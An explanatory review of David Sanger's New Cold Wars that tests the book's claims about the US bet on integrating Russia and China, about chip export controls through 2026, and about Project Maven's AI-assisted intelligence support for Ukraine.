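# David E. Sanger's New Cold Wars (2024) on AI and chips in great-power rivalry

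## What is New Cold Wars, and why does it say Washington's bet on integration failed?

*New Cold Wars*, by David E. Sanger with Mary K. Brooks, is a reported history of how the United States came to face China and Russia as rivals at the same time. Crown published it in April 2024 with the subtitle *China's Rise, Russia's Invasion, and America's Struggle to Defend the West*. Sanger covers the White House and national security for the New York Times. Brooks, a researcher and documentary maker, had already worked with him on *The Perfect Weapon*, his 2018 book on cyberattacks. The title is plural because it refers to two linked rivalries, one with each country. These stop short of direct war, and the authors expect them to last a long time.

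A cold war is a contest in which hostile states arm, spy, recruit allies and put economic pressure on each other without their armies fighting directly. The original one set the United States against the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. Much of its fighting took place in third countries such as Korea and Vietnam. The superpowers mostly tried to hold a line there, according to *From Cold War to Cold Wars*, Michael Kimmage's review of Sanger's book for the Washington think tank CSIS. The American policy of that period was containment, which meant limiting the Soviet Union's power without fighting it. Sanger also uses "containment" for the present, chiefly to mean keeping technology out of China's hands.

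Sanger and his co-author worked from an office at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, from the fall of 2022. According to the Wilson Center's *Navigating Geopolitical Tensions*, they wanted to find out how the American bet that Russia and China would join Western institutions had gone so wrong. They interviewed officials from five administrations (Clinton's to Biden's), intelligence agencies, foreign governments and technology companies. Mark Sawyer, in The Dispatch's *From Cruise Partners to Great Power Competitors*, suspects that this access tilted the book toward the White House and a small circle of officials, with Congress barely present. Many of the main sources on why Washington misjudged its rivals are also people who helped make the bet.

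The book has twenty chapters in four parts: "Dreaming of One World", "The Arc of History", "Wars, Hot and Cold" and "Fighting for Control". Three chapter titles refer to technology. Chapter 9, "A 'Sputnik' Moment", is named after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Chapter 16, "A High Fence for a Small Yard", plays on the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a short list of sensitive technologies. Chapter 19 is "The Digital War—and Its Limits". Sanger has said in interviews that the failed bet takes up roughly the first 150 pages.

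### The bet

Until the early 2010s, Sanger writes in the book, American foreign policy circles shared an "almost universally held assumption" that Russia and China would integrate themselves into the West in their own ways. The reviewer for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who quotes the passage, also quotes Sanger's verdict that people have come to regard those years as "a fantasy era". Set out as an argument, the integration assumption rests on three claims:

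- Russia had little to sell except oil and gas, so its leaders would value that revenue above territory.
- China's leaders had to keep growth going at home, so they would put off any challenge to American predominance.
- The internet would carry ideas into China faster than the Communist Party could block them, and would loosen its rule.

New Cold Wars contains the claims about revenue and growth, but the one about the internet comes from Sanger's interviews, where he links it to his memories of covering Bill Clinton. Revenue and growth were supposed to govern what Putin and Xi chose to do abroad, while the internet was supposed to weaken the Party whatever it chose. China could have stayed a dictatorship and still kept the peace, so the failure of one expectation does not show that the other failed too.

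### The evidence and the record

Sanger's first chapter describes a dinner on a yacht on the Neva River in St Petersburg in May 2002. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who would lead a mercenary revolt against Moscow two decades later, served George W. Bush, Vladimir Putin and their wives. Sanger, who was there as a reporter, told NPR that the talk on board was about Russia joining the European Union and perhaps, one day, NATO (Central Florida Public Media, *Technology and disinformation places U.S. in multiple cold wars, author argues*). Bush and Putin met about two dozen times.

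The cruise shows that powerful people held the hope, but another scene in the book suggests that Russia's security services did not. Sanger recounted it in GZERO Media's *The next era of global superpower competition*. Paul Kolbe, the CIA's station chief in Moscow, is at a holiday party with officers of the former KGB. One Russian tells him that the old enemies are now friends. A younger colleague turns on the man: "We will never be friends. You have given away the Russian state."

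Sanger's example for China is Clinton. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America's New Cold Wars, With David Sanger*, he recalled Clinton telling students at Beijing University that the internet would set them free, and that controlling debate on it would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall. Clinton did make the Jell-O remark, but in Washington, in his *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000), while asking Congress to give China permanent normal trade status. In the text of *President Clinton's Beijing University speech, 1998*, he mentions "fresh shoots of democracy" in village elections and fax machines carrying ideas, but does not predict that the internet would bring down the Party.

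This slip barely weakens Sanger's case. The Washington speech is better evidence for the internet claim than the one he misremembers, because Clinton predicted there that liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem". The hopeful view was plainly wrong on that point, since the Party learned to censor the network and track people through it, and exported the tools.

Sanger's account of the February 2007 Munich Security Conference has a more serious problem. In all three of his long interviews, he said Putin declared there that parts of Mother Russia had been taken away and must return. Sanger treats this as the warning that Washington dismissed. The text of Putin's *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy* (2007) contains no such demand. Putin attacked a "unipolar" world with one master, American wars without United Nations approval, and plans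 for missile defence in Europe. He called NATO's expansion a serious provocation and asked what had happened to Western assurances against it.

He also boasted that foreign capital accounted for up to 26 percent of Russian oil extraction, and said Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization was in its final stages. A listener who believed in integration could have taken both points as support. Sanger's account of the reply is more accurate. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, did reply the next day that "One Cold War was quite enough," a line that DW's *One Cold War Enough* (2007) used for its headline.

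The difference matters to the argument because Putin's 2007 grievance about American power was weaker evidence of a coming annexation than a claim to lost lands would have been. Ignoring such a claim would have been close to negligence. Sanger also cites Putin's essay from the summer before the 2022 invasion, which more closely matches Sanger's own paraphrase, but by then Russia had held Crimea for seven years.

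Sanger says the West took a year to impose sanctions after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 because Europeans feared losing Russian energy, but the first sanctions came in March 2014. Gutterman and Grojec's *A Timeline Of All Russia-Related Sanctions* (2018) dates the first visa bans and asset freezes to 17 March, when the European Union listed 21 officials and the United States 11. On 29 July, both sanctioned whole sectors of the Russian economy, including banks, arms and oil technology. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Timeline of EU sanctions* (2025) also dates the EU's first measures to March 2014. The mistake may be in the book too, since the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* also describes a year's delay.

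A more careful version of the claim holds up. The March 2014 measures targeted individuals, and the broad European ones came only after a Malaysian airliner was shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July, killing 298 people. In the book, Sanger writes that what stands out about 2014 is "the West's failure to grapple with this new reality" (p. 91, quoted by Kimmage for CSIS), and that judgement doesn't depend on there having been a year's delay. The EU's response to Russia's 2008 war with Georgia is an even stronger example of that failure. It issued condemnations but imposed no sanctions, as the European Parliamentary Research Service notes, although Georgia had asked for them.

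Sanger then moves to 2015, when, in his words, German Chancellor Angela Merkel signed up for Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline that would bypass Ukraine, and called Russia a reliable supplier. The agreement was signed by companies at Vladivostok on 4 September, and BASF (2015) lists the signatories as the heads or senior executives of Gazprom, BASF, E.ON, ENGIE, OMV and Shell. Merkel's role was to provide political cover by defending the project to other EU leaders as purely commercial, according to Agence Europe's *Nord Stream 2 remains bone of contention*. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) found her still making that argument two years later, against opposition from many member states and the European Commission.

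Nord Stream 2 is probably the most instructive item on Sanger's list. The revenue claim assumed that selling gas would restrain Russia. But buyers depend on a pipeline as much as sellers do, and by Sanger's account the buyers hesitated in 2014. Interdependence, the reliance of rival economies on each other's goods and markets, restrained them instead of Russia.

Sanger's last example is Xi Jinping. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that American intelligence analysts, in reports written as Xi came to power, predicted he would bide his time and focus on the domestic economy, especially jobs for young men. Sanger dates these reports to "the end of the Obama era", which can't be right if they were written as Xi came to power, since he took office in 2013. He also describes the reports without quoting them, so the reader has to trust him on how confident the analysts were. Joe Biden, who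 spent long hours with Xi when both were vice presidents, came away thinking Xi was tough but someone he could work with. The book reconstructs their conversations.

The growth claim has also held up better than the one about Russian revenue. Sanger attributed the calmer relations after the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 to China's slowing economy and its need for foreign investors. He also doubts that China will attack Taiwan while it still needs the chips made there by TSMC, a contract manufacturer. Both judgements assume that economic need can restrain Beijing, at least for a while.

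### Sanger's diagnosis, and the turn to containment

In the Wilson Center's *China's Rise and Russia's Invasion*, Sanger blamed Washington's repeated misjudgments on a mix of intelligence failure, wishful thinking, and the assumption that what motivates Americans also motivates their adversaries. The mix differs by country. He told GZERO Media that the intelligence agencies had caught on to Putin by late in the Bush years, but policymakers held back for fear of pushing him further away. The Obama administration would not name Russia as the culprit in cyberattacks on the White House and the Pentagon. Sanger puts more of the blame on intelligence in China's case, because the hunt for terrorists had drawn attention and money away from China.

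Sanger said he had shared Clinton's hopes for China: "I believed this stuff at the time I was hearing it." He was an experienced correspondent who had spent years in Asia, so his admission makes it harder to treat the assumption as the folly of a few officials.

Policy changed under Donald Trump. Sanger credits the 2017 national security strategy, which H. R. McMaster and his staff drafted, with refocusing Washington on great-power competition, and he singles out Matt Pottinger as the member of the administration who best understood China. But they lacked a president who would follow through. Sanger told the Council on Foreign Relations that Trump had not read his own strategy and talked about counterterrorism when he presented it. In a passage of the book that The Dispatch quotes, Sanger says that Trump's ego, lack of focus and pursuit of personal gain stymied his officials' work.

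Biden kept much of Trump's approach to China. He left the tariffs in place and added more, and Sanger thinks Biden's team found better tools, above all export controls on advanced chips. In his first speech to the United Nations as president, Biden said he was not seeking a new cold war. Sanger is unimpressed by that disclaimer. He told GZERO Media that a country that cuts its rival off from leading technology is "back in a new era of containment". Brooks sounds less sure that containment will work. In their joint interview for the Wilson Center, she said that the United States cannot rely on isolation and containment when economies are so interconnected, or expect the countries in between to wait while the great powers decide their future.

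### What else should they have done?

Some of the officials asked Sanger and Brooks whether they would rather Washington had not tried to bring Russia and China into the international order. Brooks told the Wilson Center that she found the question "a little bit of a false dichotomy", since one could argue for a third way, but she didn't say what that was. Sanger's advice, that the optimism needed more scepticism, is sensible but rather thin.

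The case against integration is weakest on whether the alternatives would have been better. Clinton argued in 2000 that WTO membership would not make China free overnight or guarantee that it played by the rules, but would do more good than rejection. He added that Congress could not keep China out, only decide whether Americans shared the gains. Answering him requires showing that exclusion or tougher terms would have turned out better, and the disappointments since then show only that hopes ran too high. The engagement years also produced a climate agreement with Xi, the New START treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear weapons, and joint pressure on Iran and North Korea, all of which Sanger lists with some regret.

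Sanger writes that once the world had underreacted to Russia's annexation of Crimea, a drive for the whole of Ukraine was "only a question of timing" (pp. 254–255). Kimmage, writing for CSIS, thinks this may be too linear, or may overrate what American power could have done about Putin. He argues that Putin's thinking is hard to know and that not everything Putin does is a response to the West.

The objection points to a tension in Sanger's account, which gives two explanations for Putin's attack. One is that he was set on restoring something like the empire of Peter the Great whatever the consequences, in which case firmer sanctions in 2014 might have changed little. The other is that Crimea had taught him to expect only a small penalty. That would mean he was weighing risks and benefits much as Washington assumed, and the West's error was to penalize him too lightly. The explanations could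 both be true if Putin had fixed aims and waited until he could pursue them at little risk. But how much a tougher response in 2014 would have achieved depends on how much each factor mattered, and nobody outside the Kremlin has good evidence about that.

Scholars disagree about what Washington's bet on China was. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, former Obama officials who later held senior Asia posts under Biden, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that engagement had failed to open China politically or economically as Washington expected. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, argued in the *Washington Quarterly* in 2019 that such critics had misdescribed the policy. He said it aimed mainly to draw China into international institutions and moderate its conduct abroad, and that democracy within China was a lesser hope.

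Clinton's speeches offer some support to both sides. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* presents the Washington address as his clearest statement that economic integration would bring political change. In California that April, he proposed to let China in and "let liberty spread from within", as USINFO (2000) reported. Yet on 1 March he had told an audience in Virginia that nobody knew what China would be like in twenty years, according to USINFO's *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000). Liberalisation was an aim and a selling point in a hard fight for votes in Congress, but Clinton never promised it. Sanger's retelling has Clinton forecasting the crumbling of the Communist Party, which makes a hedged bet sound certain. If Johnston is right, this mainly affects the claim about the internet, which was then not central to American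 policy. The claims about revenue and growth concerned conduct abroad, and Russia's record in Ukraine counts against that part of the bet, whatever Clinton hoped for inside China.

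## What does the book say about chips, and has its judgement held?

The policy Sanger praises most in *New Cold Wars* is the Biden administration's attempt to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. He said so to the Council on Foreign Relations, but added that he doubted it had bought as much time as the administration believed. More than two years of evidence is now available on both points.

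### Why two companies matter so much

A chip holds billions of tiny switches called transistors, joined by layers of wiring. Factories use light to print the pattern for each layer onto a disc of silicon, a step called lithography. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same space. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The newest use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, which draws finer patterns in fewer steps, with fewer chances for error. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines, according to *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026). TSMC leads in using those machines to make chips that companies such as Nvidia and Apple design. Chipmakers label each generation with a length, such as 7 or 3 nanometres. The labels no longer match any real dimension,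 but a smaller number means a newer and denser chip.

### The controls

The Commerce Department announced the controls on 7 October 2022. Sanger told the Council on Foreign Relations that they covered chips with "three nanometer circuitry and below", and the equipment to make them. The actual line was a long way behind that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the thresholds for chip factories in China:

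- logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors, the modern three-dimensional kind, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Anyone sending controlled equipment to a factory that made such chips needed a licence. Officials would refuse by default if the factory was Chinese-owned and decide case by case if a multinational owned it. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories develop or produce chips. Separate provisions covered supercomputers and finished AI chips, which the rule sorted by computing performance.

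Sanger's slip matters because a limit at three nanometres would have let through Nvidia's A100 and H100, the AI chips that the controls cut off. Those chips came from 7- and 5-nanometre-class production lines. Because 14 nanometres was already several generations old in 2022, the "small yard" was also larger from the start than his description suggests.

American rules alone could not keep advanced chipmaking tools out of China, because the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron also sell them. Sanger told the Wilson Center that Biden courted Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, to stop the most advanced machines going to China. Sanger thought this help had made Rutte a likely choice to run NATO, which Rutte has led since October 2024. But a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", with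 the threat of American penalties on foreign firms in the background. Washington also announced its controls before its partners did, and Chinese firms used the gap to stockpile deep ultraviolet machines, which they could still buy.

Sanger cites Xi's reaction to the controls as evidence that they work. When Xi met Biden at Woodside, California, in November 2023, he spent about an hour complaining about them, which Sanger said in an interview "tells you we finally actually found a sanction that works". The complaint suggests that the controls hurt, but a government can be angry about a restriction that it expects to get around. Sanger conceded in the same interview that the controls would make China work harder on its own chips, though he defended them as the only available way to gain a little time.

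### The silicon shield

Time matters to Sanger mainly because of Taiwan. The idea of a silicon shield, which he and Brooks went to TSMC to examine, runs like this:

1. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The book gives an estimate of "nearly 90%", as quoted by the United States Studies Centre. Sanger has said 90 to 95 percent in interviews.
2. China needs those chips about as much as the United States does.
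3. An invasion would stop production.
4. China will therefore hold off for as long as it needs the chips.

Brooks told the Wilson Center that they asked TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, how long the company could keep supplying both China and the United States. In the book, Liu calls a Chinese attack "unimaginable" and says, "I don't spend a second contemplating invasion." Sanger answers that military planners in Taipei and Washington were thinking about it every day. Liu's remark is poor evidence either way, since a chairman who told customers he expected a war would soon lose some of them.

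The last step is the doubtful one. Sanger asked at the Wilson Center whether faith in the shield repeats the mistake of thinking Russia would never take Ukraine. That faith does resemble the integration assumption, because both rely on economic need to restrain an ambitious leader. The shield is somewhat stronger, though, because Russia could seize Crimea and still sell gas, while China would probably lose Taiwan's chips in the first days of a war.

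Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who interviewed Sanger for GZERO Media, raised a different objection. He argued that if Washington stops China from buying Taiwan's best chips, China has less to lose from a war and more reason to build its own industry. Sanger accepted "a little bit" of this. He thinks China will build up its own capability whatever Washington does, so the shield is "a declining bet" but still worth making for the time it gains. He compared it to the long effort to delay an Iranian bomb.

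Both men treat the controls as one policy, but its two parts have opposite effects. The ban on chipmaking equipment supports the shield by keeping China dependent on Taiwan for longer, while the ban on finished chips weakens it by removing part of what China would lose by attacking. Bremmer's objection is therefore strong against the chip ban but weak against the equipment ban.

Sanger has not settled on how much time the policy buys. He told GZERO that many officials expected ten years and that they "may well be right". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he didn't think the administration had bought as much time as it thought, and that China was "still a few years away" from matching TSMC. He gave both interviews within months of the book's publication. He did not explain either figure, so his doubt is best read as a worry about Taiwan rather than a forecast.

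### What $52 billion buys

The other half of Biden's policy was to rebuild chipmaking at home. Sanger blames the decline of American chipmaking on a series of small decisions by companies to move production abroad, which nobody debated as security questions at the time. He supports the CHIPS Act but told GZERO that Congress had treated its $52 billion as "one and done", when an industrial policy needs money every year.

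Sanger compares the cost of a chip factory, $15 to $20 billion, with that of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, which he puts at about $15 billion. He thinks Congress would find $150 to $200 billion for ten more carriers if the Navy needed them, but would reject spending $200 billion on chip factories because it would see that as industrial policy. He considers the factories much more important to long-term American security than the carriers.

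At those prices, $52 billion would pay for about three factories outright, and $200 billion for ten to thirteen. But companies own the plants and pay most of the cost, so a subsidy mainly has to cover the extra expense of building in the United States. The same money should therefore support more factories than that, even after subtracting the part of the $52 billion that goes to research.

The percentages in this debate are harder to follow because each has a different base. When Sanger says the United States is "down to 14%", he means its share of world production of all chips, including the simple ones in cars and appliances. The Biden administration's target of 20% by 2030, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced in February 2024, covers only the most advanced logic chips, of which the country then made almost none. Sanger also says that the plants Biden had signed up would,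 if all of them were built, solve "about 4% of our Taiwan problem". He seems to mean that they would remove about 4% of American dependence on Taiwan, but he doesn't show the calculation.

The 14 percent figure is compatible with either of the other two, but the 20 percent target and the 4 percent figure are hard to reconcile. If Taiwan makes 90 percent of advanced chips, replacing 4 percent of its output would take about 3.6 percent of the world total. The target is more than five times that. Part of the gap may come from Intel's and Samsung's plants, which count toward the target but can't simply take over production of chips designed for TSMC's process. Sanger may also have expected the US to miss the target.

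His 4 percent figure also casts some doubt on his own proposal. If $52 billion solves 4 percent of the problem, then at the same rate another $200 billion, a programme on the scale of ten aircraft carriers, would solve about 15 percent more and leave about four fifths of the problem unsolved.

Since then TSMC has committed more of its own money than anticipated in the interview. Its first Arizona factory began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024. In March 2025, while Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips, the company raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion. The new total approaches the sum Sanger thought Congress would refuse, but the plan will take years to carry out, and TSMC still starts its newest processes in Taiwan.

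### Can the fence hold?

The closest precedent for the controls is CoCom, the informal committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan tried to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. Lind and Mastanduno of Dartmouth College are pessimistic after comparing the two. They argue that CoCom's list kept growing, that the Soviet Union got much of the technology anyway, and that enforcement set the allies against each other. Trade with the Soviet bloc was then at most 10 percent of the members' total, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

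CoCom's record is also a rough check on the hope of gaining ten years. A Pentagon official who had run the export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade.

The American list has grown quickly this time as well. In October 2023 the Biden administration lowered the performance limits for chips and extended licensing to 43 more countries, to stop Chinese subsidiaries from buying abroad. In December 2024 it added 24 types of manufacturing equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the list short had been a daily fight, because the Pentagon and other agencies kept pushing to expand it.

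Chip smuggling has been easier to find than to stop. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports of $1 billion in Nvidia chips reaching China illegally during Trump's second term, and note that the chips usually fit in a shoebox. An extreme ultraviolet machine, by contrast, is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. CoCom never controlled anything quite like it. Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviets milling machines for quieter submarine propellers after learning that French firms were already selling similar equipment. CoCom's history is therefore a better guide to the ban on chips than to the ban on ASML's best machines.

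Chinese companies could also use banned chips by renting time on them in foreign data centres. This was legal when the controls began, and Washington took four years to restrict it properly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in mid-November 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

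The rule sets "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses to train a model. Data centres that already sell more computing power than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

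The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, helps explain the timing. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026, Associated Press) reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

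### How far China has got

The controls on factories failed by their own threshold. They were supposed to stop Chinese plants making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sells 7-nanometre-class chips to Huawei. One of these chips caused alarm in Washington in 2023, when it appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 phone. SMIC made it with the older ASML machines, which can print finer patterns by repeating steps, though this causes more defects.

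But SMIC had already produced a 7-nanometre-class chip by the summer of 2022, before the rule existed, and it has not moved far since, while TSMC has gone from 5 nanometres to 2. Lind and Mastanduno credit SMIC with 5-nanometre chips. Ariel Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a more recent teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 puts SMIC's latest process in the 7-nanometre class, with better density but a large gap in efficiency. The Kirin 9030 was China's most advanced processor when it came out in late 2025, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

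Quantity is a problem for China too. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese AI chip designers are competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre-class capacity, which constrains them more immediately than their designs do.

There are signs that China's chip industry will progress faster. China has reportedly begun mass production of its own deep ultraviolet machines, though making them reliably and in volume is still difficult. Ma Tong (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reported for the state-run Global Times that Huawei expects its next AI processor in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with nine tenths of it from China. That is good evidence of demand, but the demand may come from customers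 who can't buy elsewhere.

The controls have done worse at holding back AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, 27 months after the October 2022 rule. Experts judged it a rival to leading American models, although DeepSeek had used far fewer and less advanced chips. Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value in a day. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation by forcing engineers to write more efficient code. That is plausible for software, but nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted. Lind and Mastanduno also quote an estimate that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 of the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China to match 1,000 H100s. By that estimate, the controls make training more expensive but don't prevent it.

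Sanger's doubt that officials would get the ten years they hoped for has held up well for AI models but, so far, badly for chipmaking. China is still several generations behind TSMC, and the officials have not yet been proved wrong.

### Controls as bargaining chips

The book praises the controls as a security policy, but since 2025 Washington has also used them to bargain. In April 2025 Trump restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The same month, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals that car and chip factories need, and the resulting shortages threatened production in the United States and Europe. By August Trump had allowed H20 sales again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals.

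A wider truce followed when Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China agreed to suspend further rare-earth controls and end its investigations of American chip companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The United States suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted firms, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026).

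Sanger had some warning of this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Trump, in his first term, was willing "to give away anything" for a trade deal. The second-term record is more mixed, since the rule on remote access came out days before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen. Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction", and the leaders parted without resolving their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

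The H200's history is harder to fit into the book's account. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after Beijing approved them under its own case-by-case import licences. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By 18 November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, even though Washington still allowed it (Bloomberg,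 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

TSMC makes the H200, so each one that a Chinese company depends on gives Beijing a small reason to leave Taiwan's factories alone. Beijing is choosing to give up some of that dependence by rationing the chips. This weakens the shield, as Bremmer feared, but it also supports Sanger's reply to him, because China limited its purchases even after Washington had agreed to sell.

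## What does the book say about artificial intelligence in war and diplomacy?

While Washington was trying to keep AI chips out of China, the American military was testing AI in Ukraine. Sanger describes those tests in an extract from *New Cold Wars* that the New York Times ran in April 2024. The Australian Financial Review printed a longer version, titled *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine*.

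### From Google to Palantir

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google joined that autumn through a subcontract that barred either side from announcing the deal alone. When the news broke in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, as SiliconANGLE (2018) reported, and about a dozen resigned. Sanger writes that the employees objected even though the tool might help soldiers tell civilians from militants. Google decided not to renew the contract.

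The Times puts that contract at $9 million, while the Australian version gives US$14 million. The second figure is probably a currency error, since $9 million was worth about 14 million Australian dollars in 2024. Google told its staff the contract was worth $9 million, but The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a sales executive who put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year. Sanger calls the contract "small", which describes the first deal better than the business Google hoped would follow.

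Maven moved to other contractors, though more slowly than Sanger implies. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the project. Another company then maintained the algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

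By the time Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, nearly sixty companies were building parts of Maven. Palantir, the data company that Peter Thiel and Alex Karp helped found, combined them. Its software displayed feeds from almost two dozen other Pentagon programmes and commercial sources on one screen. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, had first wanted Google to build this. Manson, interviewed by Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), described Cukor's idea as "a kind of Google Earth for war".

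Sanger says Maven "had never been to war" before Ukraine, which isn't quite right. In 2017 the team sent its first algorithms to American special operators in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human analyst had missed. But Kraus notes that more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong. Ukraine was Maven's first test in a conventional war between two large armies.

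### What the Americans shared

The Americans ran the effort from an intelligence centre nicknamed "the pit", on a US base more than 1,600 kilometres west of Ukraine. The system combined satellite and drone images with intercepted Russian communications and reports of troop movements. It mapped the battlefield, and algorithms predicted where Russian forces were heading and where they might attack. The version for Ukraine left out the most sensitive American intelligence.

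Sanger's example is a meeting between a senior American officer and one of Ukraine's top generals, held on the Polish border early in the war. The American had a tablet in his car that ran Maven over Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. The general was certain that his troops had retaken a city, but the data on the tablet suggested otherwise. He phoned a field commander and learned that the American was right. He was impressed, but also angry that American forces weren't fighting beside his own. "We can't do that," the American answered, because Biden had forbidden it.

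Biden had also ordered the United States not to target Russians directly, so the officers in the pit guided the Ukrainians toward targets but withheld precise targeting data. According to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps passed on "points of interest", often with an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The Ukrainians could find the exact positions themselves from drone video, Russian soldiers' phone signals and photographs on Instagram.

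The distinction was thin, since a drone can quickly refine an approximate location, making it nearly as useful as a precise one. But it may still have served its purpose. Sanger told the Council on Foreign Relations that Russia also refrained from attacking American banks and the arms depots in Poland, to avoid giving NATO a reason to enter the war.

### Mixed results

Commanders got a much better view of the war, but Sanger calls the overall results mixed. The Americans had hoped that soldiers in the trenches would see the same picture on phones or tablets, but field commanders said this never happened. Russia barely used electronic warfare in the first year, but then learned to confuse the drones the United States had helped provide, and sometimes to misdirect the guided rockets fired from American HIMARS launchers. Sanger thinks Ukraine's ability to hold out arguably depended more on artillery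 shells and other basic weapons.

The algorithms also had trouble recognising objects. *NYT* (York, 2024), the Kyiv Independent's summary of the Times article, adds figures from Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Sanger's verdict is fairly persuasive because many of his named sources had helped to build or expand Maven and had good reason to praise it. General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, called the war "our laboratory".

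Some simpler commercial services may have mattered more. As the invasion began, Russian hackers disabled the ground modems of Viasat, a satellite network that Ukraine used. Starlink was then often the only connection between soldiers and their headquarters. Microsoft and Amazon urged Ukraine to change a law that kept government data on servers inside the country, where missiles could destroy them. Sanger told the Council on Foreign Relations that Ukraine changed the law within a week and moved its government to the cloud.

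This help made Ukraine dependent on foreign companies. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) warn that these companies answer to investors, whose interests may differ from those of the state at war. They also note that Palantir claims to drive most of Ukraine's targeting, and that outsiders have been able to verify little of this.

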